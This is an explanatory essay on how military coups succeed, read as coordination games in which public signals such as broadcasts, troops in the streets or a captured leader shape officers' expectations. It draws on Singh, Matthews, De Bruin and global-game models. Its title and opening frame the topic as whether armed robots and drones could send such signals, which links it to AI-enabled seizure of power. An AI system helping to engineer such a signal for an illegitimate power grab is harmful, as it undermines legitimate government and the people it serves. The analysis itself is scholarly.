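# Soldiers in the streets as a signal of military support in coups, and whether robots could send it

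## What is a coup, and why does its outcome turn on what soldiers expect?

A coup d'état is an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the head of government or head of state. Plotters often command only a fraction of the armed forces, and the outcome then depends on what the rest do. One school of research holds that officers decide what to do by guessing what their colleagues will do, and that troops visible in the capital are one of the signs they use. Officers might guess differently if they saw armed robots and drones in the streets instead. No plotters on record have tried this, so we can only infer the effect from how ordinary coups work.

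### What counts as a coup attempt

The usual academic definition comes from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), which counts an event as a coup attempt if the military or other elites within the state try, illegally and overtly, to unseat the sitting executive. The attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne admit that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but it settles some awkward cases. Under this definition, the Soviet hardliners who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in August 1991 failed.

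A coup's perpetrators must come from inside the state. This distinguishes a coup from a revolution, which the masses carry out, and from a civil war, in which the rebels need no ties to the government. It also rules out foreign invasions, such as the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979. Mutinies don't count as coups because mutineers have a more limited aim; when Nepalese police revolted against their officers over bad food rations, they never challenged the prime minister. Plots and rumours don't count because nobody has yet acted openly, and because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. The definition requires no minimum number of deaths, and most coup attempts are bloodless, though some have started civil wars.

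In a self-coup, or autogolpe, a leader who already holds office uses illegal means to take powers that belong to the courts or the legislature. Powell and Thyne leave self-coups out, and the Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2018* (2018) lists them among events that do not count as coups. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, told Daniel Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that the best full example is Venezuela, where the executive weakened one check on its power after another and it is hard to name the day the old legal order ended. Coup plotters, by contrast, must win obedience away from someone who already has it, usually within hours.

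Scholars disagree about whether soldiers must take part in an attempt for it to count as a coup. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, requires the involvement of some part of the military, police or security forces. Powell and Thyne also count attempts by civilian insiders, because civilians sometimes start a coup and the military later decides whether it will succeed. They cite Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, whose 1962 attempt failed because he could not win support throughout the military. Excluding such attempts would overstate how often coups succeed.

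Three groups matter once a coup attempt begins: the plotters who launch it, the loyalists who defend the government, and the fence-sitters, who are commanders waiting to see which side will win before they choose. Most of what follows is about the fence-sitters.

### How often coups succeed

Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, tabulate coups in about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. Of 10,764 country-years (one country in one year), 463 contain a failed coup and 376 a successful one. A coup was therefore attempted in about one country-year in thirteen, and succeeded in 45% of those. Coups have become somewhat rarer in recent decades, while the success rate has stayed roughly level. The regimes that fell were younger than those that survived an attempt, with an average of under six years since their last transition compared with more than eleven.

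The 45% success rate is probably too low, because some of the 463 failures may never have begun. Baker and colleagues took their data from the Cline Center, a University of Illinois research centre that keeps a worldwide register of coups. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) explains that the register includes conspiracies, which are plans thwarted before the plotters acted. Baker and colleagues found 198 failed cases labelled "conspiratorial" and no successful ones. They read these as weak attacks that few people joined. It seems at least as likely that most were plots the authorities stopped in advance, in which case we can learn little from them about how a small coup fares once it starts. Excluding all 198 raises the success rate to 376 out of 641, or 59%.

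A more recent count gives a similar result. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Excluding the conspiracies, 54% succeeded. None of these figures is exact, because the Cline Center added 94 events in January 2025 and another 67 in February 2026, and its definition includes self-coups and attempts by outsiders. Still, a coup that gets under way seems to have roughly an even chance of succeeding.

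### Battle, election or coordination game

According to *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks review of *Seizing Power*, scholars had written much about the origins and consequences of coups but little about what happens during them. In the book, Singh compares three ways of understanding a coup to explain why some attempts succeed and others fail, drawing on 471 attempts and some 300 hours of interviews.

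Suppose an army has ten brigades. Two join the plotters on the first morning, and the other eight have not committed themselves. Six of those eight brigades' commanders would privately rather keep the government.

If a coup is a battle, the side with the greater military power wins. The government can call on eight brigades and the plotters have two, so the government should defeat the attempt easily if the brigades are about equally strong.

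If a coup works like an election, the side with more support wins. The government wins here too, because most of the uncommitted commanders prefer it. The votes can also be the public's. A reviewer for the political science site Good Authority, who describes the view this way, recalls once arguing that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys showed that citizens overwhelmingly opposed military rule. Singh replied with the counterexample of Mali, and the reviewer conceded the point.

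If a coup is a coordination game, each commander wants to do what the others do, so he acts on what he expects them to do. The side that the commanders expect to win therefore wins. With ten brigades split as above, either side could win. Two brigades can take the country if the other eight commanders come to believe that the army has accepted the change.

The two pictures are harder to tell apart in real data than in a made-up army. Baker and colleagues report that 71 of the 82 coups that the register marks as popular succeeded. This figure fits the election picture, but it also fits the other one, because every officer can see a crowd in the street, and the crowd may affect the outcome by changing what officers expect of each other.

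### One commander's choice

The argument for the coordination picture is easiest to follow with numbers. These are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Take the commander of one of the eight uncommitted brigades and give him these payoffs:

| | The coup succeeds | The coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He joins | +2 | −5 |
| He stays loyal | −2 | +1 |

A commander who joins a successful coup is promoted, and one who stays loyal to a government that survives gets a smaller reward. A commander who backed the fallen government loses his post. The worst result is joining a coup that fails, which can mean prison or execution. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* likewise notes that in real coups, people on the ground cannot easily tell whether an attempt will work, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

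Let p be his estimate of the chance that the coup succeeds. His expected payoff is 2p − 5(1 − p) = 7p − 5 if he joins and −2p + (1 − p) = 1 − 3p if he stays loyal. These are equal when p = 0.6, so he joins only if he thinks the coup has at least a 60% chance of success.

A quicker way to get the same threshold is to compare his two possible mistakes. Joining a coup that fails leaves him 6 points worse off than staying loyal (−5 instead of +1), and staying loyal when the coup succeeds leaves him 4 points worse off than joining (−2 instead of +2). The threshold is therefore 6/(6 + 4), or 0.6. Baker and colleagues use this rule in their model, a global game, in which each participant has slightly different private information. Someone who joins gains b if the coup succeeds and loses k if it fails, while someone who stays out gets zero, so people join when the chance of success is at least k/(b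 + k).

A commander who knows only that a coup has begun, and how often past coups have succeeded, would initially put its chance of success between 45% and 59%. With these payoffs, that is too low for him to join, so he stays loyal until he learns more.

He mostly needs to learn what the other commanders will do. Suppose the coup succeeds if at least six of the ten brigades join it, and all eight uncommitted commanders face the payoffs above. If each is sure that the other seven will join, he expects the coup to have at least nine brigades whatever he does. Then p is 100%, and he gets +2 by joining and −2 by holding out, so all eight join and the coup succeeds. If each is instead sure that the other seven will stay loyal, he expects the plotters to have only three brigades even if he joins. He then gets −5 by joining and +1 by staying loyal, so all eight stay loyal and the coup fails.

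Game theorists call each of these outcomes an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only his own choice. The brigades, the weapons and the commanders' wishes are the same in both. Only the expectations differ, and in each case they turn out to be correct.

A coup also differs from an election because the commanders' preferences alone do not decide the outcome. With the payoffs in the table, all eight commanders do better by joining a successful coup (+2) than by helping the government survive (+1), yet the whole army can stay loyal. If the six commanders who prefer the government instead get +1 for joining a successful coup and +2 for staying loyal when it fails, their threshold rises from 60% to 70%. They still join if they are all certain that the coup will succeed.

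Davidson says in his interview with Filan that if two-thirds of an army support the incumbent and all of them know this about each other, a rebel third cannot win, because the loyalists outgun it. But if those two-thirds do not know how their colleagues feel, even a tenth of the army may be able to succeed in a coup that most soldiers dislike. Force therefore still matters a good deal in the coordination picture, but the battle picture is roughly right only when everyone's loyalties are already clear.

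The table leaves out the option of waiting, which fence-sitters take whenever they can. A brigade that stays in barracks risks less than one that picks a side, but it also does nothing to stop the plotters, so an army full of fence-sitters probably helps whoever already seems to be in control.

### Common knowledge and public signals

The eight commanders could easily coordinate if they could meet and vote, but during a coup they cannot, and private messages are a poor substitute. An old puzzle about two generals shows why. The generals can win only if both attack, and they can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends word that he will attack at dawn. He cannot tell whether the message arrived, so he will not move without a reply. The second general replies, but he cannot tell whether his reply arrived, so he wants an acknowledgement before he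 moves. However many messages get through, the sender of the last one does not know whether it arrived.

*Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (2016) describes the version of this coordination problem that economists use. Two players each choose a risky action or a safe one. The safe action always yields the same moderate reward. The risky action yields the highest reward if conditions are right and both players choose it, but less than the safe action if only one does. Even if both players know that conditions are right, they may play safe because each is unsure what the other knows.

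To act together, soldiers need common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Seven colonels may each have heard privately that the president has lost the army's confidence. But if none of them knows that the others have heard it, none can count on the others to act on it. Asking is also risky, because the person they ask may be loyal to the president.

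A public signal, such as a broadcast on national radio or a column of armour in the main square, gets around this difficulty because everyone can see or hear it and knows that the others have too. One broadcast reaches every garrison at once, and each commander who hears it can assume that his colleagues are listening. Good Authority notes that Singh took much of this from Michael Chwe, whose book *Rational Ritual* is about common knowledge. Public signals help plotters most when they suggest consensus, meaning that most of the armed forces back the coup or at least accept it.

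Silence can work as a signal of this kind. Davidson, speaking to Filan, gives an example from Singh's book in which plotters gather the senior commanders in one room and announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup. Some have agreed, others have been vague, and a few may be appalled. Each looks round for objections, and when nobody objects, each has seen the others stay silent and knows that they saw him do the same, so an announcement that may have been false at first can be close to true by the end of the meeting.

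In practice, commanders do not need perfect common knowledge, which the generals in the puzzle could never reach. The commander in the example needs to be only 60% confident. But his confidence depends on believing that enough of the others have reached their own thresholds, and their confidence depends partly on what they believe about him. Something that everyone has seen can change all of these beliefs at once, while private information about one colleague changes them very little.

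This is also why an army can dislike its government for years without overthrowing it. Davidson describes soldiers who hate a regime but believe that the rest of the military supports it. Each expects the others to arrest him if he moves against it. They would, even if they hate it too, because arresting him is their job and a soldier who refuses falls under suspicion himself. In the worked example, stronger dislike can be represented by doubling the reward for joining a successful coup from +2 to +4, which lowers the commander's threshold from 60% to 50%. A commander who gives the coup a 10% chance is still far below that threshold and stays loyal, so something other than discontent has to persuade him that the coup is likely enough to succeed.

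Kenneth Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, questions how widely such models apply. He argues that game theory must be grounded in a social understanding of the country, because a place where bloodless coups are routine needs a different analysis from Chile, where the 1973 coup broke with a long democratic history. The objection is fair, but it bears less on the logic of the game than on the source of the commanders' initial guesses. In a country used to coups, a report of soldiers at the radio station may be enough to convince an officer that the outcome is settled. In a country that has never had one, he may take the same report as the work of a few madmen and want much more evidence before he believes that the army has sided with the coup.

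## What is the evidence that expectations decide coups?

The case for the coordination picture rests mostly on the list of 471 coup attempts and the interviews in Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014). The list covers every attempt that Singh could identify between 1950 and 2000. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) reports that 238 of them, or 51%, succeeded. Singh used the interviews with coup participants mainly to reconstruct seven attempts in Ghana.

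### What Ghanaian officers told Singh

Anderson counts ten coups or coup attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, with plotters from every level of the military hierarchy. Singh sorts coups by the plotters' level because a general and a sergeant have very different means of persuading an army.

| Level | Who leads the coup | Ghanaian cases in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Usually generals | 1975, 1978 |
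| Middle | Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who run the fighting units | 1967, 1972 |
| Bottom | Enlisted men, sergeants and officers up to captain | May 1979, June 1979, 1981 |

Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the officers told Singh their own politics had little to do with the side they took. They had considered their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers, and both led them to the side more likely to win. According to The Strategy Bridge, they were unwilling to sacrifice their men to a lost cause and reluctant to start a firefight inside their own army. For an officer who thinks this way, a wrong guess about the winner may end his career and get his soldiers killed.

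This is the most direct evidence, because it concerns what commanders were thinking when they chose a side. Its weakness is that the officers were talking years later, and "I went with the winner to spare my men" is a comfortable way to explain having helped a junta into power. Some of them probably had stronger political feelings at the time than they later admitted. Still, Singh heard much the same account from men who had fought for governments and men who had fought against them, in both successful and failed coups, and it is hard to see why they would all have settled on the same excuse.

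### Making a fact

Singh calls what successful plotters do "making a fact". He described the process on the radio shortly after the failed Turkish coup of July 2016, in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook Military Coup Edition*. Plotters first create doubt about whether the government is still in charge, and then claim to be in charge themselves. The claim is usually premature, but if the commanders of the key units believe it, they make it true by supporting the junta and suppressing its opponents.

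This explains why plotters have so often tried to seize the radio station. Orbach stresses that, on Singh's account, they waste their airtime if they use it to argue that their cause is just. A speech about corruption gives a commander little idea of what his colleagues will do, and he probably knew about the corruption anyway. An announcement that the rest of the army has already joined bears directly on what he needs to know. Even if he doesn't believe it, he has the same reason to join if he thinks enough other commanders will believe it.

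A broadcast can therefore matter more than an extra brigade. In the earlier example of a ten-brigade army, plotters who privately win over a third brigade are still three short of the six they need, and the other seven commanders may never hear about it, whereas they would hear a broadcast. Silence afterwards also helps the plotters, because if hours pass and no loyalist commander has contradicted them, each listener has more reason to think that nobody will. In Ghana in 1967, by Singh's account, the plotters' messages produced a "fog of coup" that discouraged senior officers from opposing them. It was enough for the plotters that these officers hesitated, even if they never joined the coup.

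Generals can often do without the radio. They can call the other commanders to a meeting, as in Davidson's example of the room where nobody objects, or issue orders through the usual channels. According to Albrecht and colleagues, Singh thinks low-ranking plotters lack the "soft power" to make a coup look like an accomplished fact.

The message also has to be believable. Singh told On the Media that the plotters in Turkey had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement, which lacked credibility. A general who shows his face and says he is taking charge is risking his life, so viewers infer that he expects to win. In another of Singh's examples, cited in The Strategy Bridge, Hugo Chávez's attempt to overthrow Carlos Andrés Pérez's government in Venezuela had widespread support but failed after the plotters put out a garbled message.

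### What the battle and election pictures leave out

Singh found that the higher the rank of a coup's ringleaders, the more likely the coup was to succeed. If a coup were a battle, mid-ranking officers ought to do best instead, because they command the fighting units directly.

Albrecht and colleagues made a similar comparison of 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017. Coups by "elite officers" succeeded 76.4% of the time and coups by "combat officers" 29% of the time, which works out at about 146 successes in 191 attempts and 83 in 286. These categories don't exactly match rank. An elite officer is one who already belongs to the political leadership, such as a defence minister, a chief of staff or a member of a ruling junta. Gamal Abdel Nasser therefore counts as a combat officer when he led the Egyptian coup of 1952 and as an elite officer in 1954, when he was still a colonel but sat on the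 junta. According to another dataset, 40 of the elite-officer coups had no general among the plotters, and 49 of the combat-officer coups had one.

Many coups involve little bloodshed, which also counts against the idea that they are decided like battles. Orbach notes that losers in a coup usually surrender or run, where a beaten army in a war might fight on. Some coups hardly involve troops at all. The Thai army used no tanks when it took power in May 2014, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* Still, De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood?*, finds that just under half of all coup attempts involve deaths. Singh told On the Media that violence is a sign of weakness, since plotters who can convince the army have no need to shoot at it. That is plausible, but deaths in nearly half of attempts suggest that plotters often do meet resistance.

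The view of coups as elections doesn't easily explain why some popular coups fail and some unpopular ones succeed, or why so many officers said they had not backed the side they believed in. Neither view explains well why the plotters lost in Moscow in August 1991, when they had the support of the high command and far more force than their opponents.

### Do generals win because they have more soldiers?

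Mitchell Sutton, reviewing Singh for the journal *Australian Outlook*, finds the case studies convincing but the statistics less so. The statistics rely on two correlates of success, the plotters' rank and the outcomes of earlier coups, and Sutton thinks both could have other explanations. For example, higher rank may bring more hard power.

Force alone could plausibly explain the gap between 76% and 29%. A colonel commands the troops in front of him, but a general can order thousands of men into the capital through the normal chain of command, and some of them may not learn until later that they were taking part in a coup. A defence minister also knows how the government plans to protect itself.

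A general's force depends largely on expectations, because he controls his brigades only as long as each colonel thinks the other colonels will obey. Rank therefore probably brings both force and credibility, and we cannot separate their effects using the success rates alone. We would need to compare coups in which senior plotters had few troops or junior plotters had many, and there are too few well-documented cases to conclude much from them.

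In Ghana, however, low rank was no great obstacle. After the attempt of May 1979 failed, the authorities jailed its leader, Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings. On 4 June a group of disgruntled soldiers freed him and overthrew the ruling generals, and he seized power again at the end of 1981. Two of Singh's three coups from the bottom succeeded. A handful of cases from one country can't overturn a pattern across hundreds of attempts, but they suggest that a discredited government can make up for a plotter's low rank.

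Singh also finds that coups are more likely to succeed in countries where earlier coups succeeded. Singh reads this as evidence about beliefs, since an officer who has watched three governments fall expects the fourth to fall as well. Another explanation is that some states are weak and so keep losing to plotters. Singh's statistical models partly address this. Sutton notes that they include fixed effects, which control for a country's permanent characteristics by comparing it only with itself over time. They do not control for things that change, such as an army getting better at coups with practice.

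Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's review, doubts the argument for a different reason. If a respected officer leads the new attempt, his colleagues can blame the earlier failures on incompetent plotters and ignore them. This seems right for a well-known general but less so for an unknown captain, because a commander who knows nothing about the plotters has little except the country's history to go on.

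### Capturing the leader

A larger and more recent test concerns the leader the plotters want to remove. In *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, an article in *Armed Forces & Society*, Matthews (2025) studied 387 coup attempts from Powell and Thyne's list, covering 1950 to 2017, of which 193 succeeded. He used news reports, biographies and histories to determine whether the plotters had captured the leader in each attempt. A leader counted as captured if the plotters detained him at any point during the attempt, even if he later escaped or died in their custody, but not if they only surrounded him.

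Matthews then used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how strongly capturing the leader predicts success. The model controls for other factors, including whether a general led the coup, whether the country was a democracy, its wealth and growth, the size and funding of its army, and the time since the last coup. With those factors held at their median values, plotters had about a 25% chance of success if they failed to catch the leader and about an 84% chance if they caught him, a roughly sixteenfold difference in odds.

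Capture could have this effect through force, because a president in a cell cannot give orders or call for reinforcements. It could also work through expectations, because a government that cannot protect its own leader looks finished. Some of Matthews's cases fit the second account very well. When plotters arrested Donald Reid Cabral, the leader of the Dominican Republic, in April 1965, most of the armed forces stayed passive. Members of the National Police, which the state had built up as a counterweight to the army, joined the rebels or took off their uniforms and disappeared into the crowd, although nobody had defeated them. In Mali in 2020, the captured president Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta read out his resignation on television and asked whether he really had a choice. The National Guard confined itself to protecting embassies.

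In the attempted coup in Saigon in November 1960, force mattered mainly because it kept alive the belief that the government could survive. Plotters took the broadcasting stations and the army headquarters and closed the airport, but the presidential guard drove them back from the palace with gunfire. That gave President Ngo Dinh Diem's circle time to appeal to two infantry divisions outside the city, which came in and surrounded the rebels. The divisions had to decide whether Diem was still worth rescuing, and he was still in his palace, asking to be rescued. In this case at least, it makes little sense to ask whether force or expectations decided the outcome.

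A more serious problem is that capture may be partly a result of success. A leader counts as captured no matter when during the attempt it happened, so the figures include leaders seized in the first hour and perhaps some whose own guards handed them over once the outcome was clear. A well-supported plot is also more likely both to catch the president and to win. The effect of capture is therefore probably smaller than the gap between 25% and 84%, though it is unlikely to be zero. To isolate the part of the effect that works through beliefs, researchers could compare captures that the other commanders heard of immediately with captures that stayed secret for a day, but they would need more than a yes-or-no measure of capture.

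### Guards and other counterweights

Matthews also found that presidential guards make leaders much harder to capture. These are small elite units, outside the army's chain of command, that live close to the leader and protect him. Plotters had a 55.6% chance of capturing a leader without a guard and a 28.1% chance of capturing one with a guard. Guards helped even when a general led the coup, cutting the chance of capture from about 69% to 39%.

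Combining the two sets of estimates gives a rough idea of how much a guard reduces a coup's chance of success. If capture raises the chance of success from 25% to 84%, and a guard lowers the chance of capture from 56% to 28%, then a guard lowers the plotters' overall chance from about 58% to 42%. This calculation takes both effects at face value, so it is more likely to overstate the guard's effect than to understate it.

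It also leaves out the guard's own ambitions. Matthews excluded coups that the guard had helped to plan. That is reasonable for measuring how well guards protect a leader when they want to, but a president has to worry about whether they will want to. ADF's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023) recounts how Niger's presidential guard put down an attempted coup in March 2021, two days before Mohamed Bazoum's inauguration. In July 2023 the same guard, under the same general, Abdourahamane Tchiani, detained Bazoum in his residence, which was inside the guard's base.

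The political scientist Erica De Bruin has studied counterbalancing, in which rulers set up guards, militarised police or militias to offset the regular army. Her article combines data on security forces in many countries with 16 case studies, according to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d'état*. She finds that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist and less by making it harder for the plotters to coordinate.

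This finding is compatible with Singh's account, even though it puts motives ahead of coordination. The payoff table from the earlier example shows how. A militia commander whose force the plotters are likely to disband might get −1 instead of +2 from joining a successful coup, because he loses his force but keeps his freedom. If his other payoffs stay the same, staying loyal when the coup succeeds now leaves him only 1 point worse off than joining would have, while joining a coup that fails still leaves him 6 points worse off than staying loyal. His threshold for joining therefore rises from 60% to 6/7, or about 86%. His choice still depends on who he expects to win, but the plotters have to make him almost certain of their success before he joins. When the army's commanders know that he is likely to fight, they also become less confident in the coup.

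Matthews, however, found no significant link between the number of counterweight forces and the failure of coups. This contradicts the other evidence less than it seems to, because the model controlled for the leader's capture. If counterweights protect governments largely by keeping plotters from capturing the leader, that control would have hidden most of their effect. Missing data on these forces also shrank the sample.

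Counterbalancing also carries risks. De Bruin (2020), in *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, argues that it breeds resentment in the regular army, which can provoke new attempts. If each attempt is half as likely to succeed but there are twice as many of them, the ruler is no safer. Resisting a coup can also lead to civil war. About a quarter of civil wars begin with splits in the security forces after a failed coup, according to De Bruin (2016), in *How Coups Escalate to Civil War*. Sutton observes that Singh's model depends on both factions caring more about avoiding a fight within the military than about their own interests and beliefs. This is often the case, but not always, as these civil wars show.

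### Could any outcome refute the theory?

Once a coup's result is known, it is easy to explain it by beliefs, saying that the plotters convinced everyone if it succeeded or that their message was flawed if it failed. Rabinowitz makes a version of this complaint about Singh's reading of the Ghanaian attempt of 1967. Singh treats the attempt as a near-success that shows the power of messaging, but by his own account it collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters. To Rabinowitz, the officers' loyalty seems to have mattered more than coordination.

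She is also puzzled that Singh begins with the events of 1975, when Ghana's military ruler, Acheampong, purged mid-level officers and took more power for himself. Most scholars would not call this a coup, and Powell and Thyne's definition excludes it. These events were clearly not a battle or an election, so they do very little to show that coups are better understood as coordination than as either of those.

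Critics raise Turkey most often. The 2016 plotters took over the state broadcaster and later CNN Türk, but still lost. President Erdoğan spoke to the country through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and every major opposition party denounced the coup. Orbach concludes that Singh's emphasis on the broadcast is somewhat dated, because no one can now silence every channel, and that Singh's dismissal of street protest should be reconsidered. In the On the Media interview, Singh had attributed the failure to the plotters leaving CNN Türk on the air until after Erdoğan had used it, and to their statement being anonymous. Both points are sensible, but one can always find points like these once the outcome is known.

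Singh's theory can still be tested. It would be wrong if commanders who firmly believed that a coup had won regularly fought for the government anyway. Rank and past outcomes are known before a coup begins, so nobody can adjust them to fit the result. Knowing the result could influence how someone rates the quality of a message, so the broadcasts would need to be rated by people who do not know how the coups ended.

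Orbach also objects that Singh studied too narrow a range of coups. Seven of his eight case studies come from one country, and his list of coups begins in 1950, which leaves out those in interwar Europe, China and Japan. Orbach has studied two coup attempts from before 1950 in which, he argues, ideology and people outside the army mattered a great deal.

In the German plot of 20 July 1944, assurances that the whole army had joined at first swayed many officers. News that evening that Hitler was alive ended the coup, because everyone involved assumed that soldiers steeped in Nazism would not follow their generals against him. In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, and for a day the high command was split. Then the emperor ordered the army to suppress the rebels and said that he would lead the Imperial Guard himself if the generals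 did not act. After that, nobody of importance could go on supporting them.

Both cases refute the claim that ideology is irrelevant, but they are much weaker evidence against the coordination theory itself. A German colonel who privately despised Hitler still had to consider what his sergeants would do, and every Japanese officer knew from the emperor's order what every other officer was about to do. Ideology can decide a coup by determining what people expect each other to do. On that reading, Singh's mistake was to treat it only as a private preference.

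### The coups that nobody launched

All these success rates cover only coups that somebody decided to attempt, which may be their most important flaw. Baker and colleagues observe that many studies examine what makes coups succeed once they have begun, but few explain the attempt and its outcome together. *Coups and Regimes*, a working paper, lists 23 coups in Bolivia between 1950 and 1984 and none in Mexico under authoritarian rule from 1917 to 2000. The statistics therefore count Bolivia many times but leave out Mexican officers who weighed their chances and decided against a coup.

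An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that generals and majors each get ten opportunities for a coup, with chances of success of 10%, 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, and that rank doesn't affect those chances. The generals have a lot to lose, so they act only when the chance is at least 60%. The majors are desperate and act on all ten. On average the generals will succeed 80% of the time and the majors 55%, and a researcher who saw only the attempts would conclude that higher rank makes coups more likely to succeed. The real gap is much wider, so rank probably does help, but some of the gap may exist only because senior officers can wait for a good moment.

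Selection can also hide an effect. A strong presidential guard should deter most plotters, and those who go ahead may have help from inside the palace. Comparing actual attempts would then make guards look less useful than they are. Matthews tried to correct for this with a two-stage model that first estimates whether a coup takes place and then whether the plotters capture the leader. He reports that the main results held in nearly all the alternative tests. Such corrections work best when some factor affects the decision to launch a coup but not its outcome. Such a factor is hard to think of, because almost anything that tempts officers to act also improves their chances.

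The same problem affects the theory of making a fact, because plotters who have quietly won over most of the commanders beforehand will find it easy to reach a microphone and will also tend to win. Their broadcast then announces a consensus that already existed. Rabinowitz similarly suggests that plotters may get access to the airwaves, and find a receptive audience, only because the army already regards the government as illegitimate. The strongest evidence that a signal can create a consensus therefore comes from cases where the plotters plainly lacked one at the start. In those cases, testimony from officers who changed sides during the coup is better evidence than any success rate.

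## How can one public signal tip an army?

The ten-brigade army described earlier could go either way, and a theory that allows both outcomes cannot predict much. Baker and colleagues avoid this problem with their global game, in which officers' differing private information about the government's strength often leaves only one possible outcome. In the same model, a broadcast or a crowd that everyone can see may change that outcome, even if it conveys little new information.

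### Setting up the game

Suppose an army has so many officers that no single one can decide the result. Each officer either joins the coup or stays out. The coup succeeds if the share who join, A, is at least θ, the strength of the government. An officer gets b for joining a successful coup, −k for joining a failed one and zero for staying out. Baker and colleagues call the players citizens but note that the analysis applies equally to military officers.

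If θ is zero or less, the government falls even if nobody joins, and if θ is above 1, it survives even if everyone does. Between those values, if every officer knows θ exactly, either outcome is possible, as with the ten brigades.

Suppose each officer has only a private reading of θ, equal to the true value plus his own random error. A colonel who has heard complaints in the mess may put θ at 0.35, while another who has visited a loyal regiment puts it at 0.45. The errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ, so a small σ means most readings are close to the truth. A low reading suggests a weak government, so an officer joins if his reading is below some cutoff, x*.

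Only one cutoff can work if officers' private readings are accurate enough compared with what everyone knows in common. An officer whose reading is far below zero joins regardless of what he expects his colleagues to do, because the government is almost certain to fall anyway. An officer with a slightly higher reading knows that many colleagues probably have readings low enough to make them join for certain, so he joins too, which makes joining worthwhile for officers with still higher readings. The same reasoning works downward from officers with readings far above 1, who stay out regardless of what the others do, and the two chains of reasoning meet at the cutoff.

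### The formula

Two conditions determine where the cutoff lies. One concerns how many officers join. When the government's strength is θ, the share of officers with readings below x* is

A = Φ((x* − θ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Fewer officers join against a stronger government, so there is one critical strength, θ*, at which just enough of them do:

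Φ((x* − θ*)/σ) = θ*.

Governments at or below θ* fall, and stronger ones survive.

The other condition is that an officer whose reading is exactly x* must be indifferent between joining and staying out, since officers with lower readings join and those with higher readings don't. By the rule for the single commander, he must therefore put the chance of success at k/(b + k).

When σ is very small, his own reading tells him far more than anything he knew beforehand, so he thinks the true θ is equally likely to lie above or below it. The chance that θ is at most θ* is then Φ((θ* − x*)/σ). Because the bell curve is symmetric, this equals 1 − Φ((x* − θ*)/σ), and by the first condition that is simply 1 − θ*. Setting 1 − θ* equal to k/(b + k) gives the result:

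θ* = b/(b + k).

The coup succeeds if θ is at most b/(b + k). We can also see this without the algebra. An officer at the cutoff cannot tell whether he is more hopeful or more cautious than his colleagues, so he thinks any share of them, from none to all, is equally likely to join. He therefore sees a 70% chance that at least 30% of them join, and a 1 − θ* chance that at least θ* of them do.

If b = 1 and k = 1, the threshold is 0.5. If b stays at 1 but k rises to 3, because failed plotters face a firing squad instead of a prison sentence, the threshold drops to 0.25. The table shows the share of officers who join in each case, assuming that σ is 0.1 and that officers have only their private readings.

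| | Threshold θ* | Joining if θ = 0.2 | Joining if θ = 0.4 | Joining if θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1, k = 1 | 0.5 | over 99% | 84% | 16% |
| b = 1, k = 3 | 0.25 | 43% | 1.5% | almost none |

A government that 40% of its officers could overthrow falls in the first case but is quite safe in the second, even though in both cases the officers could easily remove it if they all agreed to. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), which uses the same kind of model to explain why revolts are rare, describes a range of governments like the one in the second case, which people could bring down but leave alone.

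The commander in the earlier example would gain 4 points by joining a successful coup and lose 6 by joining a failed one, so his threshold is 4/(4 + 6), or 0.4. The plotters needed four of the eight uncommitted brigades, or 0.5. If we treat those eight as a large group, the global game predicts that the coup fails unless something changes what the commanders believe about each other.

### Why a public signal counts for more

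Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, worked out how much more weight people give to public information than to private information. They had central banks in mind. In their model, each person wants to choose an action that is close to the true state of the world and also close to what everyone else chooses. Everyone sees a public signal y, and each person also has a private signal x. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error, which is α for the public signal and β for the private one. The number r, between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about matching each other. Each person then chooses

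(αy + β(1 − r)x) / (α + β(1 − r)).

If the two signals are equally accurate and nobody cares about matching (r = 0), each signal gets half the weight. If r is 0.5, the public signal gets two-thirds of the weight, and if r is 0.8 it gets five-sixths. Morris and Shin call this overreaction, but in the model it is rational to give the public signal extra weight because it helps each person predict what the others will do.

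For example, suppose a broadcast suggests that 30% of officers would be enough to bring the government down, while a colonel's private sources suggest 70%. If both are equally accurate, his best estimate is 50%. He knows that his colleagues all heard the 30%, and he guesses that their private sources told them 50% on average, so he expects their average estimate to be 40%. By the same reasoning, he expects the average colleague to think that the others' estimate is 35%. Each further step gives his private sources less weight and brings him closer to the broadcast's 30%.

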